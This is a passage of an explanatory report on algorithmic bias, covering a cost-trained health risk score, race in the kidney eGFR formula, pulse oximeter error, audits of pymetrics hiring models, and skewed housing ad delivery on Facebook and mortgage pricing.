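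The score predicted cost, the label it was trained on, about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, later health care costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The score was roughly calibrated to cost but not to illness, just as a risk score can be calibrated to arrests but not to offending.

Comparing only average scores would not have revealed the problem. Black patients were at the 52nd percentile on average and White patients at the 50th, so the score appears to favor Black patients slightly. But Black patients averaged 1.9 chronic conditions and White patients 1.2, so a score based on need would have shown a much wider gap.

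### Why accurate cost predictions understate illness

Suppose hospitals and insurers spend $3,000 a year on each of a White patient's chronic conditions and $2,400 on each of a Black patient's. If both patients have four conditions, the White patient costs $12,000 and the Black patient $9,600. A model that perfectly predicts both figures ranks the White patient higher, although the two are equally ill. If the cut-off is $12,000, the Black patient needs a fifth condition to reach it.

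These figures are invented, but they produce a gap close to the real one of 4.8 conditions versus 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

Equally ill patients cost different amounts even though everyone in the sample had insurance. Poorer patients may still struggle to get to a clinic, take time off work or find child care. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests that some received care late. The relationship with the doctor may also matter. In a trial the researchers cite, Black patients accepted more preventive care when they were randomly assigned a Black doctor.

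To measure the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated a score with no racial gap in health. They swapped a White patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That figure shows how large the gap was, but a better model would probably not reach it. The simulation compares patients by illnesses recorded during the year, and this information isn't available when the score is calculated. Recorded illness is also an imperfect measure of need. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits, so doctors may have missed more of their conditions. If so, the true gap was larger.

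### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then used the hospital's data to train three models in the same way but with different labels. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
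|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the score to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the Black share of the patients ranked as highest risk. Those patients also accounted for almost as much of the avoidable cost, the part a care programme can hope to reduce, as the patients selected using total costs. A hospital that wants to save money therefore has little reason to prefer total costs.

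The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The researchers and the company then tried a label that combined health with cost, keeping the same inputs and training method. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias, though it comes from a test on past data rather than from a programme that used the new score to enrol patients.

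A hospital that can only train on costs may do better by giving the model less information. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) used a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They trained one cost model on everything available and another only on current health, excluding past spending and demographics. Whatever the size of the programme, the second model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients.

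Their rule is to leave out an input if, among otherwise similar people, it is linked to the label in one direction and to the true outcome in the other. Suppose two patients have the same diagnoses, but one spent far less last year. Low past spending predicts low future spending, so a cost model gives her a lower score. If she spent little because she rarely sees a doctor, she may have more undiagnosed illness, so the model should have given her a higher score. But a hospital without a good measure of need cannot check the link with the true outcome, so it has to rely on judgement.

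A small sample can help a hospital choose between labels. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, estimated how much data a neural network would need to learn the patterns in each group's records. If a label picks out similar patients in both groups, the two estimates should be close. Using 1,024 patients from the cost example, they found that the estimates for high-risk Black and White patients differed clearly when cost was the label, but not significantly when chronic conditions were. The method only compares labels that have already been proposed, so it would not have helped a company that had collected only cost data.

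### What happened to the score

Obermeyer and colleagues did not name the product. In October 2019, New York's health and financial regulators identified it as Impact Pro, which UnitedHealth Group's Optum division sold to hospitals. According to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), the regulators told the company to either show that the product did not discriminate or stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do". That was true, but the hospital was using it to find people who needed care.

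The company also said that hospitals should consider other things besides the score, above all the doctor's knowledge of the patient. At the hospital in the study, these other considerations made little difference to the share of Black patients among those enrolled. It was 19.2%, and would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised it to 26.9%.

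Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, told Fierce Healthcare that the study covered only one academic medical centre and that the fault might lie in how the centre used the tool. The manufacturer's national analysis partly answers this objection because it found the same bias in the scores themselves. However, it does not show how other hospitals used the scores, and it excluded people who were uninsured or had public insurance.

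It is unclear how New York's inquiry ended or whether hospitals received a corrected score. The problem probably extends beyond Impact Pro. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten widely used tools by how well they predicted costs.

### The kidney formula

Other medical formulas have included race deliberately. The best-known one uses the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, to calculate the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR). A lower eGFR means worse kidney function. For years, some versions of the formula gave Black patients a higher eGFR than other patients with the same blood test result.

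The difference mattered most for transplants. In the United States, as *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains, a patient can start building up waiting time when the eGFR falls to about 20. Suppose a formula adds 16% for Black patients. A White patient whose result is 18 qualifies, but a Black patient with the same blood test gets 18 × 1.16, or 20.9, and does not. The Black patient has to wait until the unadjusted figure reaches 17.2. If kidney function falls by two points a year, the adjustment delays eligibility by 1.4 years.

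In 2020, two professional bodies set up a task force, which recommended an equation without race. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national waiting list, required race-neutral calculations for new registrations from July 2022. People already on the list got no benefit until January 2023, when the OPTN began requiring hospitals to give Black candidates the waiting time they would have had under a race-neutral formula.

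Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published a study of the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2026. HealthDay reports that the study covered 181,314 candidates, and that 21,119 of them had received a correction by June 2025. The median gain was 1.7 years, and the gains totalled 51,061 years. The transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings immediately after the change and then levelled off, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

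This is better evidence than most fairness reforms have, because the study measwures transplants after a real policy change. But it compares periods before and after the change, and transplants overall were increasing at the time, so the policy may not explain the whole rise. The correction also changes people's places on the waiting list without adding any kidneys. ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* reports that transplant rates had begun to fall again in newer data.

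Many patients could not prove how much waiting time they had lost because of the old formula. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* examined 274 eligible Black patients at one transplant centre in 2024. Of these, 109 received extra waiting time, while 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records. Patients who received no extra time were more likely to have only recent blood tests, taken when they were already on dialysis. The correction therefore tends to miss people who saw a kidney specialist late, and the formula may have caused some of those delays.

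The race adjustment was only one of several obstacles. *Sociodemographic Disparities in Adults with Kidney Failure*, a meta-analysis, found that Black patients had 20% lower odds than White patients of joining the waiting list, and 60% lower odds of receiving a transplant from a living donor, which does not depend on time spent waiting.

### Whether to keep race in a formula

The main argument for keeping race as an input is that it makes predictions more accurate. Asian Americans tend to develop diabetes at a lower weight than White Americans, so in an example from Corbett-Davies and colleagues, a model without race would miss some Asian patients who would benefit from a test. Defenders of using all the available data, such as the economist Charles Manski (cited by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues), add that an input can improve a prediction without causing the illness.

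Removing race from kidney function estimates can also harm the Black patients it is meant to help. Doctors use these estimates to set the doses of some drugs, so an estimate that is too low could lead them to prescribe too little.

Opponents of race adjustments regard race as a crude substitute for whatever causes the difference. The Digital Medicine Society, which publishes advice on removing race from clinical formulas, argues that doctors should tailor treatment to the most relevant evidence about the patient instead of a broad racial category. A race adjustment can also make the effects of unequal care look like biological differences. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,144 less a year than White patients with the same illnesses. A formula that predicted cost from diagnoses and race would therefore give Black patients lower scores than White patients with the same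 diagnoses.

Including race in a formula is easiest to justify when the formula predicts a direct measure of illness and including race helps patients get care they would otherwise miss. Diabetes screening meets both conditions, but a score trained on spending fails the first. The kidney formula is harder to judge because it estimates kidney function, not spending. Even if the average difference between groups was real, the race adjustment was wrong for many individuals and delayed treatment for people who were already less likely to get a transplant. That seems a good enough reason to remove the adjustment from waiting list decisions, but not to drop race from every formula.

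KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have given up race-based tools. Twelve health systems around Philadelphia dropped race from four formulas, and AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms* reports that 721 patients moved onto or up the transplant list after the change to the kidney equation. McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026) reports that progress elsewhere is uneven, even for that equation. One reason, the California Health Care Foundation argues, is that changes are hard to coordinate when clinicians, software vendors, specialty societies and insurers share responsibility for the formulas.

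### Instruments that misread some patients

Bias can also come from the device that takes the measurement, before anyone chooses a label or a formula. Pulse oximeter readings vary with skin colour and can show a safe level when a darker-skinned patient's oxygen is dangerously low. Okwei (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity*, cites research linking these missed cases to a higher risk of death.

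In the intensive care records that Velichkovska and colleagues studied, oximeter readings were typically too high, and the error was larger for Black patients than for White patients. Oxygen levels measured in the artery were almost the same in the matched groups, with typical values of 97.6% for Black patients and 97.4% for White patients. The typical oximeter readings were 99% and 98%, which were 1.4 points too high for Black patients and 0.6 points too high for White patients.

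The average difference is under a point, but the error can be much larger for an individual. Suppose a warning system alerts staff when oxygen falls below 90%. If a patient's true level is 88% but the oximeter reads three points high, the system receives a reading of 91% and no alert sounds. If developers later train a model to predict low oxygen readings, the records will count this patient as not having one. The input and the label then contain the same error, so the model can look accurate for Black patients while missing some who need oxygen. Only a different measurement, such as an arterial blood sample, would reveal the problem.

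Biased readings also make it easier for a model to identify a patient's race. Velichkovska and colleagues' models could distinguish Hispanic from Black patients with an area under the curve of 0.74, although that comparison included only 222 patients per group. The models distinguished Black from White patients about as well. For Hispanic and White patients, the area under the curve was 0.67.

Replacing the oximeter would not fully solve this. Models that used blood pressure without oxygen readings still scored 0.64 at distinguishing Black from White patients, where guessing would score 0.50. That was with pressure measured by an arm cuff, and the score was 0.63 with a line in the artery. The frequency of measurements was much less informative, at 0.57. Because a model can still pick up race after it is deleted from the data, a hospital has to check how well its models work for each group,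 and the people doing the checking need a record of patients' race.

### Checking models in use

Such checks often find differences. SCORE2, which European doctors use to estimate the ten-year risk of heart disease, adjusts its predictions to the average risk in each of four regions, but that average can be wrong for groups within a region. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, published in 2025, describes Dutch studies in which SCORE2 performed worse for poorer people and people of non-Dutch origin. The researchers who ran those studies recommended that doctors combine the score with their own judgement for these patients.

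A score's accuracy can also vary with age. A 2026 review, *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, cites a test of QRISK3, another heart-risk score, on participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The score overestimated risk, by as much as 20% among older people. UK Biobank volunteers tend to be healthier than the general population, which may explain part of the error.

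Researchers often do not look for such differences. Okwei cites a review in which only 5 of 84 studies of surgical decision-support tools reported any analysis of equity. Another review found that only 30% of the dermatology AI programs it identified came with data on their use in darker skin.

There is even less evidence on whether repairs work in practice. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies, including the one by Obermeyer and colleagues. Five added protected traits such as race to the model, four removed them and three changed the label. Most of the studies reported success, but none tested its method in real clinical use. The review covers only work published up to November 2022.

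Studies of patients' health after a tool is introduced are more informative than tests on old records. Okwei describes one in which a computer system monitored patients' symptoms and clinicians followed up. These patients had fewer symptoms than patients who received usual care, and the improvement was larger among non-White and lower-income patients. The study tested the software and the clinicians together, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from each.

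## Hiring records: four million applications scored by one vendor

Employers can't check the scores of applicants they turn away in the way hospitals can check a medical score against blood tests. Hiring models therefore tend to learn from people a company has already chosen, and can pick up any bias in those choices. Upturn (2018), a research group, listed Amazon, Target and Hilton among the employers testing or adopting predictive hiring tools. In an interview with Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani recalls that Amazon almost deployed a hiring tool that had learned a bias against women from its training data. Amazon abandoned the tool, which screened résumés. If most past hires were men, such a model can learn to give a college softball captain a lower score, even if the data omits the applicant's sex.

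The vendor pymetrics tried to avoid this problem by replacing the résumé with online games. Bommasani and colleagues obtained its records for December 2018 to December 2022, covering 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The jobs ranged from warehouse work to financial analysis. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

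### Learning from current staff

Applicants play 12 or 16 short games that measure traits such as processing speed, trust and planning. In one, they pop balloons, which is meant to show how willing they are to take risks. The software turns their play into a list of numbers. The version that Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues examined in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021) produced 64 numbers for each applicant.

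Each client's model gives higher scores to applicants who play like the client's current staff, so the client influences the model mainly by choosing which employees to include, typically 50 to 100 high performers.

A trait can be more common among a company's staff than among other people without helping anyone do the job. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith that risk aversion looks very different in someone at the poverty line than in someone who has never missed a meal. If most of a bank's analysts grew up comfortably, a model could give higher scores to applicants who play the balloon game the way people from comfortable backgrounds do. Bana guesses that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race, though the study did not test this.

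The company tried to prevent such bias. Before launching a model, pymetrics ran it on a separate group of more than 10,000 past players, with equal numbers from each racial group, and checked that the selection rates met the four-fifths rule. If a model failed, staff looked for a fairer combination of features and did not launch the model unless they found one. Wilson and colleagues inspected the code and data and concluded that pymetrics did what it promised. The company funded the audit and four of its employees co-wrote the paper, but the outside auditors controlled the methods and results.

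An evenly mixed sample of past players can differ greatly from the people who apply for a particular job. The audit covered only the tests before launch. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) describes frequent further checks on real applicants, because the applicant pool can strongly affect the results. Bommasani and colleagues examined those applicants.

### Pooled rates and single jobs

On average, the models recommended 58% of applicants for a position. Across all positions, they recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold. The company's earlier research had also found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny.

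Bommasani and colleagues then repeated the calculation for each position. They counted a position as having an adverse impact on a group if the group's selection rate failed the four-fifths rule and the gap was statistically significant.

| Applicants | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
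| Black | 52.5% | 82 of 772 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 47 of 883 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 6 of 748 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 4 of 877 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

About a tenth of the positions tested received a quarter of the applications from Black applicants, because some positions attract far more applicants than others. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the flagged positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have passed. The problem affected Black applicants in 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions but only 3.1% of sales positions.

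A simple example shows how pooling can hide such gaps. Two jobs each receive 100 applications from group A and 100 from group B:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower rate / higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Job 2 | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Both jobs | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.0 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule badly, but when the jobs are pooled, both groups have a selection rate of 60%. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) illustrates the problem with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs.

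In the pymetrics data, dilution probably matters more than cancellation, since only four positions had an adverse impact on White applicants. Suppose nine of ten equal-sized jobs select 60% of each group, while the tenth selects 60% of group A and 30% of group B. Group B's pooled selection rate is then 57%, which gives a pooled ratio of 0.95 even though the ratio in the tenth job is 0.5.

Pooling can also create a gap that doesn't exist in any single job. Suppose one job has a selection rate of 80% for both groups and another has a rate of 40%. If three-quarters of group A apply for the easier job and three-quarters of group B apply for the harder one, the pooled rates are 70% and 50%. The ratio is 0.71, even though the two groups have equal rates within each job. A vendor's pooled figure can therefore hide a real gap or show one that no job has. US guidelines apply the rule to each job,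 but New York City's guidance for its audit law appears to tell auditors to merge data from different employers.

Measuring each position makes the results less certain, because the samples are smaller and there are hundreds of tests. Even if every model were fair, some positions would fail by chance. The researchers used a standard correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. Without it, they would have flagged 136 positions for Black applicants instead of 82.

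Race was missing for about 60% of applicants, partly because employers could choose not to let pymetrics collect it. The researchers included only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, which excluded more than half of the 1,746 positions from the comparison for Black applicants. They expect their totals to understate the problem, which is likely for the number of people affected, but the share of positions with adverse impact could be higher or lower among the excluded positions. Many applicants also lived outside the United States, and the most common city was London, so the four-fifths rule is only a benchmark for some of these jobs.

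Some reports of the study misstate its findings. Stanford HAI says 26% of Black applicants applied to the flagged positions, but that figure is the share of their applications; the share of applicants was 30.70%. It also reports that the tools increase racial bias. The study cannot establish this because it has no record of whom the same employers would have chosen without pymetrics. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (2026).

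### Whether the gap reflects who applies

A defender of the models could reply that unequal selection rates reflect who applies. An employer might have 100 White applicants, of whom 55 pass, and 100 Black applicants, of whom 50 pass. The ratio of the Black selection rate to the White rate is 0.91. The employer then recruits more widely and attracts another 100 Black applicants, of whom 20 pass. More Black applicants now pass, but their selection rate drops to 35% and the ratio to 0.64, so the wider recruiting has caused the employer to fail the four-fifths rule.

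The pre-launch tests give this objection some support. If the flagged models passed those tests on an evenly mixed sample, as pymetrics says all its models do, the gap in real use came at least partly from differences between that sample and the actual applicants.

But the objection explains less than it seems to, because comparing applicants within each position already removes any gap caused by groups applying for different jobs. The remaining gap reflects differences in how people played the games, weighted by how closely their play resembled that of current staff. These differences justify rejecting someone only if they predict how well that person would do the job. The data contain no measure of job performance, so Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether the rejected applicants would have been good employees or whether a fairer model would have worked as well.

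Bana recommends that employers test this by letting a random subset of applicants through the first stage, whatever their scores, and seeing how they fare. If applicants with low scores did as well as those with high scores, the employer would have no reason to keep using the model. If low-scoring applicants did worse, by a similar amount in every racial group, the objection would be much stronger. Until an employer or pymetrics produces such evidence, the gap is a good reason to investigate these models, though it doesn't prove that the models rejected better-qualified people.

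### Rejected everywhere

Sharing a vendor can also affect individual applicants, whatever their race. Someone who plays the games badly once may be judged on that result by several employers, because pymetrics stores it and reuses it for 330 days. In 42 cases, different employers used the same model, so someone who applied to both would get the same score from each. Few people in the data applied to two such employers, but models that are merely similar can also reject the same person.

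Bommasani and colleagues tested for this by comparing how often people were rejected everywhere with how often it would happen if each decision were independent. Models rejected 41.8% of applicants on average, so a rough estimate for someone who applies to four positions is:

0.418 × 0.418 × 0.418 × 0.418 ≈ 3%

The real figure was 10%. The researchers used a more careful baseline, based on the rejection rate of each position people applied to, and the observed rate still exceeded it for every number of applications. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4%, or about 20 people, got no recommendation, compared with about 1 in 6,000 under the rough estimate. The result for four applications is more reliable because it comes from 35,712 people. Most applicants (84%) applied to only one position.

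These figures treat "not recommended" as a rejection. The assumption is reasonable because a position attracts 2,404 applications on average, more than a recruiter can easily read, but the researchers could not see employers' final decisions.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier field experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Bommasani's team treated résumés with the same name and other key traits as one applicant, and counted how often that applicant heard back from nobody. If companies had responded independently, 33.3% of applicants with four applications would have heard back from nobody, and the observed rate was 28.9%. Over the whole dataset, the difference was small enough to be chance (p = 0.69). The researchers therefore suggest that the extra repeated rejection at pymetrics may be distinctive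 to employers sharing a vendor.

This comparison is less informative than it sounds, because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and those differences alone can produce repeated rejection. Consider a pool in which half the applicants have a 70% chance of rejection at each employer and half have a 14% chance. The average is 42%, close to the pymetrics rate. If four employers with no software in common judge these people separately, the share rejected by all four is:

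(0.7⁴ + 0.14⁴) / 2 ≈ 12%

That is slightly more than the 10% in the pymetrics data. The records show that the same people were rejected repeatedly, but they can't show how much of this happened because the employers shared a vendor. A better comparison would follow real people who applied both to employers using pymetrics and to similar employers using other methods.

The researchers could also ask what would have happened if people had applied more widely. A model always gives the same score for the same gameplay, so pymetrics could run applicants' old results through models that had never scored them. It did this for a random sample of applicants, producing usable results for 939 people and 495 models. Even the least successful person passed 52 of the models.

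Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers simulated a more realistic set of applications. For each person, they listed every model that had scored anyone scored by one of the same models as that person. The lists averaged 145 models per person, compared with the 1.23 that had actually scored them. They then drew models at random from each list. A person needed 25 applications to bring the chance of rejection by every model drawn below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Passing would only have put the application in front of a recruiter, so getting an interview could take many more.

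### Whether a shared algorithm costs people jobs

Repeated rejection is also the complaint in a lawsuit against Workday, another vendor. But Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that algorithmic monoculture does not necessarily leave more people out of work. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be without a job however employers choose.

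In their example, two firms each hire one of three candidates, A, B and C. If both firms use the same ranking, with A first and C last, the first firm hires A and the second hires B, even though the first firm rejected B. If the firms use different rankings, one person is still left out, though it may not be C. When the rankings are random, each candidate has a one in three chance of ending up without a job, whether or not the firms share a ranking.

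This is a good reply to the claim that monoculture creates unemployment, at least if employers fill all their vacancies, but it is less reassuring about who ends up unemployed. Hedden and Raghavan argue that the same people need not lose out year after year, because any decent algorithm will respond to new credentials and recent work. But a pymetrics score was based on stored game results, so it could reflect neither for up to 330 days, which is a long time for someone looking for work.

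They give more weight to the objection that one algorithm uses less information than many. If a test overlooks 20% of good candidates, a good candidate who takes that same test at three firms has a 20% chance of being overlooked by all three. With three independent tests that each overlook 20%, the chance is 0.8%. The number of jobs is the same, but under the shared test more jobs go to weaker candidates.

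In the paper's simulations, firms hired better people when each made its own noisy estimate of 1,000 candidates than when all shared one estimate. They did best when they shared a score that averaged all the separate estimates. So the problem is relying on a single measurement, and a vendor could reduce it by combining several. That may be too expensive, because someone has to collect the extra information. Earlier work by Raghavan and Jon Kleinberg showed that each firm can have good reason to adopt a more accurate shared algorithm even when all of them would hire better people if they kept their own methods, though the loss in that model was modest.

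Using different vendors may not provide independent judgements either. The pymetrics models date from 2022 or earlier, and some employers now have language models read applications. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten language models from different companies choose between pairs of candidates. They tested each model before and after post-training, when developers train it to be more useful. The share of candidates whom at least nine of the ten models usually rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. If each model's decision were an independent coin toss, the share would be about 1%. Most of the increase came from closer agreement about qualifications, so some of these candidates may have been the weaker of the pair. The experiment used short synthetic profiles, and no employer acted on the results.

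Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection is that a shared system may stop learning. A hiring platform that stops showing someone to recruiters can't observe how that person would have performed, which is known as the selective labels problem. If every employer relies on that platform, none has separate records that might reveal a mistake. In simulations of repeated choices between two options, people who shared all their records more often failed to identify the better option than people split into separate groups.

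A shared algorithm could avoid this by deliberately trying candidates whose estimates are uncertain. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study of a Fortune 500 company's hiring data in which such an algorithm selected a more diverse set of candidates than algorithms that always picked the highest estimate, because the estimates for minority candidates were more uncertain. An individual employer has little incentive to take chances on such candidates, since a bad hire hurts that employer while every client of the vendor benefits from what the algorithm learns.

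## Housing records: advertising, mortgages and shelter

Hiring records include the people who applied, but bias in housing can begin before anyone applies, when an advertising platform determines who sees an advertisement for a home. Someone who never sees it doesn't know what they missed, and the landlord has no record of them.

### Who sees the advertisement

Facebook decides which members of an advertiser's chosen audience see an ad. Each time there is space for an ad on someone's screen, Facebook holds an auction among the ads that could fill it. The result depends on the advertisers' bids and on how relevant Facebook expects each ad to be to that person. An ad open to everybody can therefore be shown mostly to one group.

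Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested this by buying ads. Facebook tells advertisers the sex of the people an ad reached but not their race, so the researchers inferred race from location. They uploaded a list drawn from North Carolina's public voter records, which include race, with White voters from some regions, such as Raleigh–Durham, and Black voters from others, such as Charlotte. Facebook reports where people saw an ad, so a viewer in Raleigh–Durham was presumably White and one in Charlotte presumably Black.

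For housing, they ran each ad a second time with the races swapped between regions, to cancel out local tastes. If an ad appealed more to people around Raleigh–Durham, whatever their race, and 60% of its viewers lived there, its audience would appear to be 60% White in the first run and 40% White in the second. The average, 50%, would correctly show no racial difference.

The housing ads all had the same target audience and bidding strategy, but they varied in whether the home was for sale or rent and whether it was cheap or luxurious. Ads for cheap houses to buy reached an audience that was about 51% Black, while the audience for luxury rentals was over 72% Black. The evidence of skew is this gap of about 20 points between two housing ads shown at the same time. The 72% figure alone proves little, because an ad unrelated to housing also reached a mostly Black audience.

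The gaps were wider for jobs. Ads for lumber work reached an audience over 90% male and over 70% White, while ads for janitors reached one over 65% female and over 75% Black. Other advertisers' bids can't explain this, since all the job ads competed for the same people at the same time with the same budget.

Much of the skew came from Facebook's prediction of who would be interested. The researchers made stereotypically male and female pictures almost completely transparent, so that users saw only a white square. When the researchers targeted all US users, men still made up 58% of the audience for the "male" squares, compared with 44% for the "female" ones. Users could not have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so software must have been reading the image files.

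An advertiser's daily budget also affected who saw the ad. With the same ad and target audience, a very low budget produced viewers who were over 55% male, while a high one brought the male share below 45%. This is probably because women cost more to reach, so an advertiser with a small budget loses more of the auctions to show them ads. A landlord with little to spend could therefore skew an ad's viewers toward men without knowing it.

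Ali and colleagues found strong evidence that neutral targeting doesn't guarantee a neutral audience. But they measured only their own ads, so they can't say how housing ads in general are delivered. They also don't claim that every skew is wrong.

### What the Meta settlement changed

In June 2022, the US government sued Meta, Facebook's owner, over housing ads and settled the case at once. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to stop offering housing advertisers a tool that found users similar to a group such as their existing customers. It also paid $115,054, the maximum penalty at the time, according to the department's page on the case.

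The more novel part was a Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who see a housing ad with the people who could have seen it. If men would be expected to get 50% of an ad's views but get 40%, and women get 60%, the variance is:

½ × (|50% − 40%| + |50% − 60%|) = 10%

This is the share of views that would have to move from one group to the other to match the expected split. The system narrows the gap by raising or lowering the advertiser's bids for different users. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and zip code.

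The two sides then agreed on targets, which the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out in a letter to the court. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the variance by sex to 10% or less for 91.7% of housing ads with more than 1,000 views, and the variance by race to 10% or less for 81% of them. An outside reviewer, Guidehouse, verified that Meta met its targets from May to August 2024. But Guidehouse relied on figures from Meta and did not buy ads of its own.

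In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) bought ads and ran each one twice, labelling it as housing in one run to switch on Meta's mitigation system. In all 18 comparisons by race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. This probably overstates how well the system works a little. The researchers couldn't see Meta's expected split, so they estimated it from the average audience of the adjusted ads, which makes those ads look closer to the target.

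Along with this improvement, Meta's system reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%, over all 36 comparisons, including those by sex. In four of six comparisons using a hair product ad, both groups being compared saw the ad less. The researchers also tried splitting the budget between groups, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system. The loss therefore came from Meta's design and could have been avoided without giving up fairness.

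The settlement terms also have gaps. They count views rather than people, so an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. They also give every ad equal weight, however many views it receives. Since 19% of ads may exceed the 10% limit for race, Meta could meet the target without balancing the largest ads. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% received 79% of all views. Imana and colleagues don't show that Meta exploited either gap, but a reviewer who checks only the agreed targets would not notice if it did.

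Meta said in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it would extend the system to job and credit ads, which the settlement did not require. Imana and colleagues found that the system had little effect on those ads. Their hair product ad reached an audience that was 60–65% Black without the system, 55–60% when labelled as a job or credit ad, and about 43–44% when labelled as a housing ad. They tested only one ad this way, but the result suggests that the voluntary version was much weaker than the one a court could enforce.

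The settlement appears to have expired on 27 June 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* listed no extension as of November 2025. The settlement's obligations applied only during its term, so Meta no longer appears to be required to run the system, and it is unclear whether it still does. The government's promise not to sue over the same allegations covered the same period, but the government permanently gave up claims dating from before the settlement.

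Berty Bannor, a lawyer at a Dutch women's rights organisation, said in an October 2026 interview for Anadolu Agency's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had found that Meta discriminated by sex when showing job ads. The case drew on tests in which the campaign group Global Witness placed real job ads with neutral pictures and wording.

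### Interest rates and refusals

Mortgages are much better documented than advertising. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires most US lenders to report each application, their decision and the applicant's race. The usual difficulty in identifying bias is that a lender may have charged one borrower more because that borrower was riskier.

*Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) avoids much of this problem by studying loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that cover the loss if a borrower defaults. The companies set the guarantee fee mainly by the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. If two borrowers match on both, default risk gives the lender little reason to charge them different rates.

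In a 2019 version of the study, Black and Hispanic borrowers still paid 0.079 percentage points more in interest on loans to buy a home and 0.036 points more on refinancing. On a $300,000 loan, the larger gap costs about $237 a year. Online lenders also charged these borrowers more, but the gap was 40% smaller than at traditional lenders. The researchers found discrimination in loan refusals among lenders in general but none among online lenders.

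The published version is less favourable to online lenders. Their racial gaps in interest rates were similar to other lenders' on the guaranteed loans, and smaller only on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which serves many first-time buyers. Even without data on a borrower's race, software can set higher rates for people who are unlikely to shop around, so Black and Hispanic borrowers will pay more if they have fewer lenders nearby or compare fewer offers.

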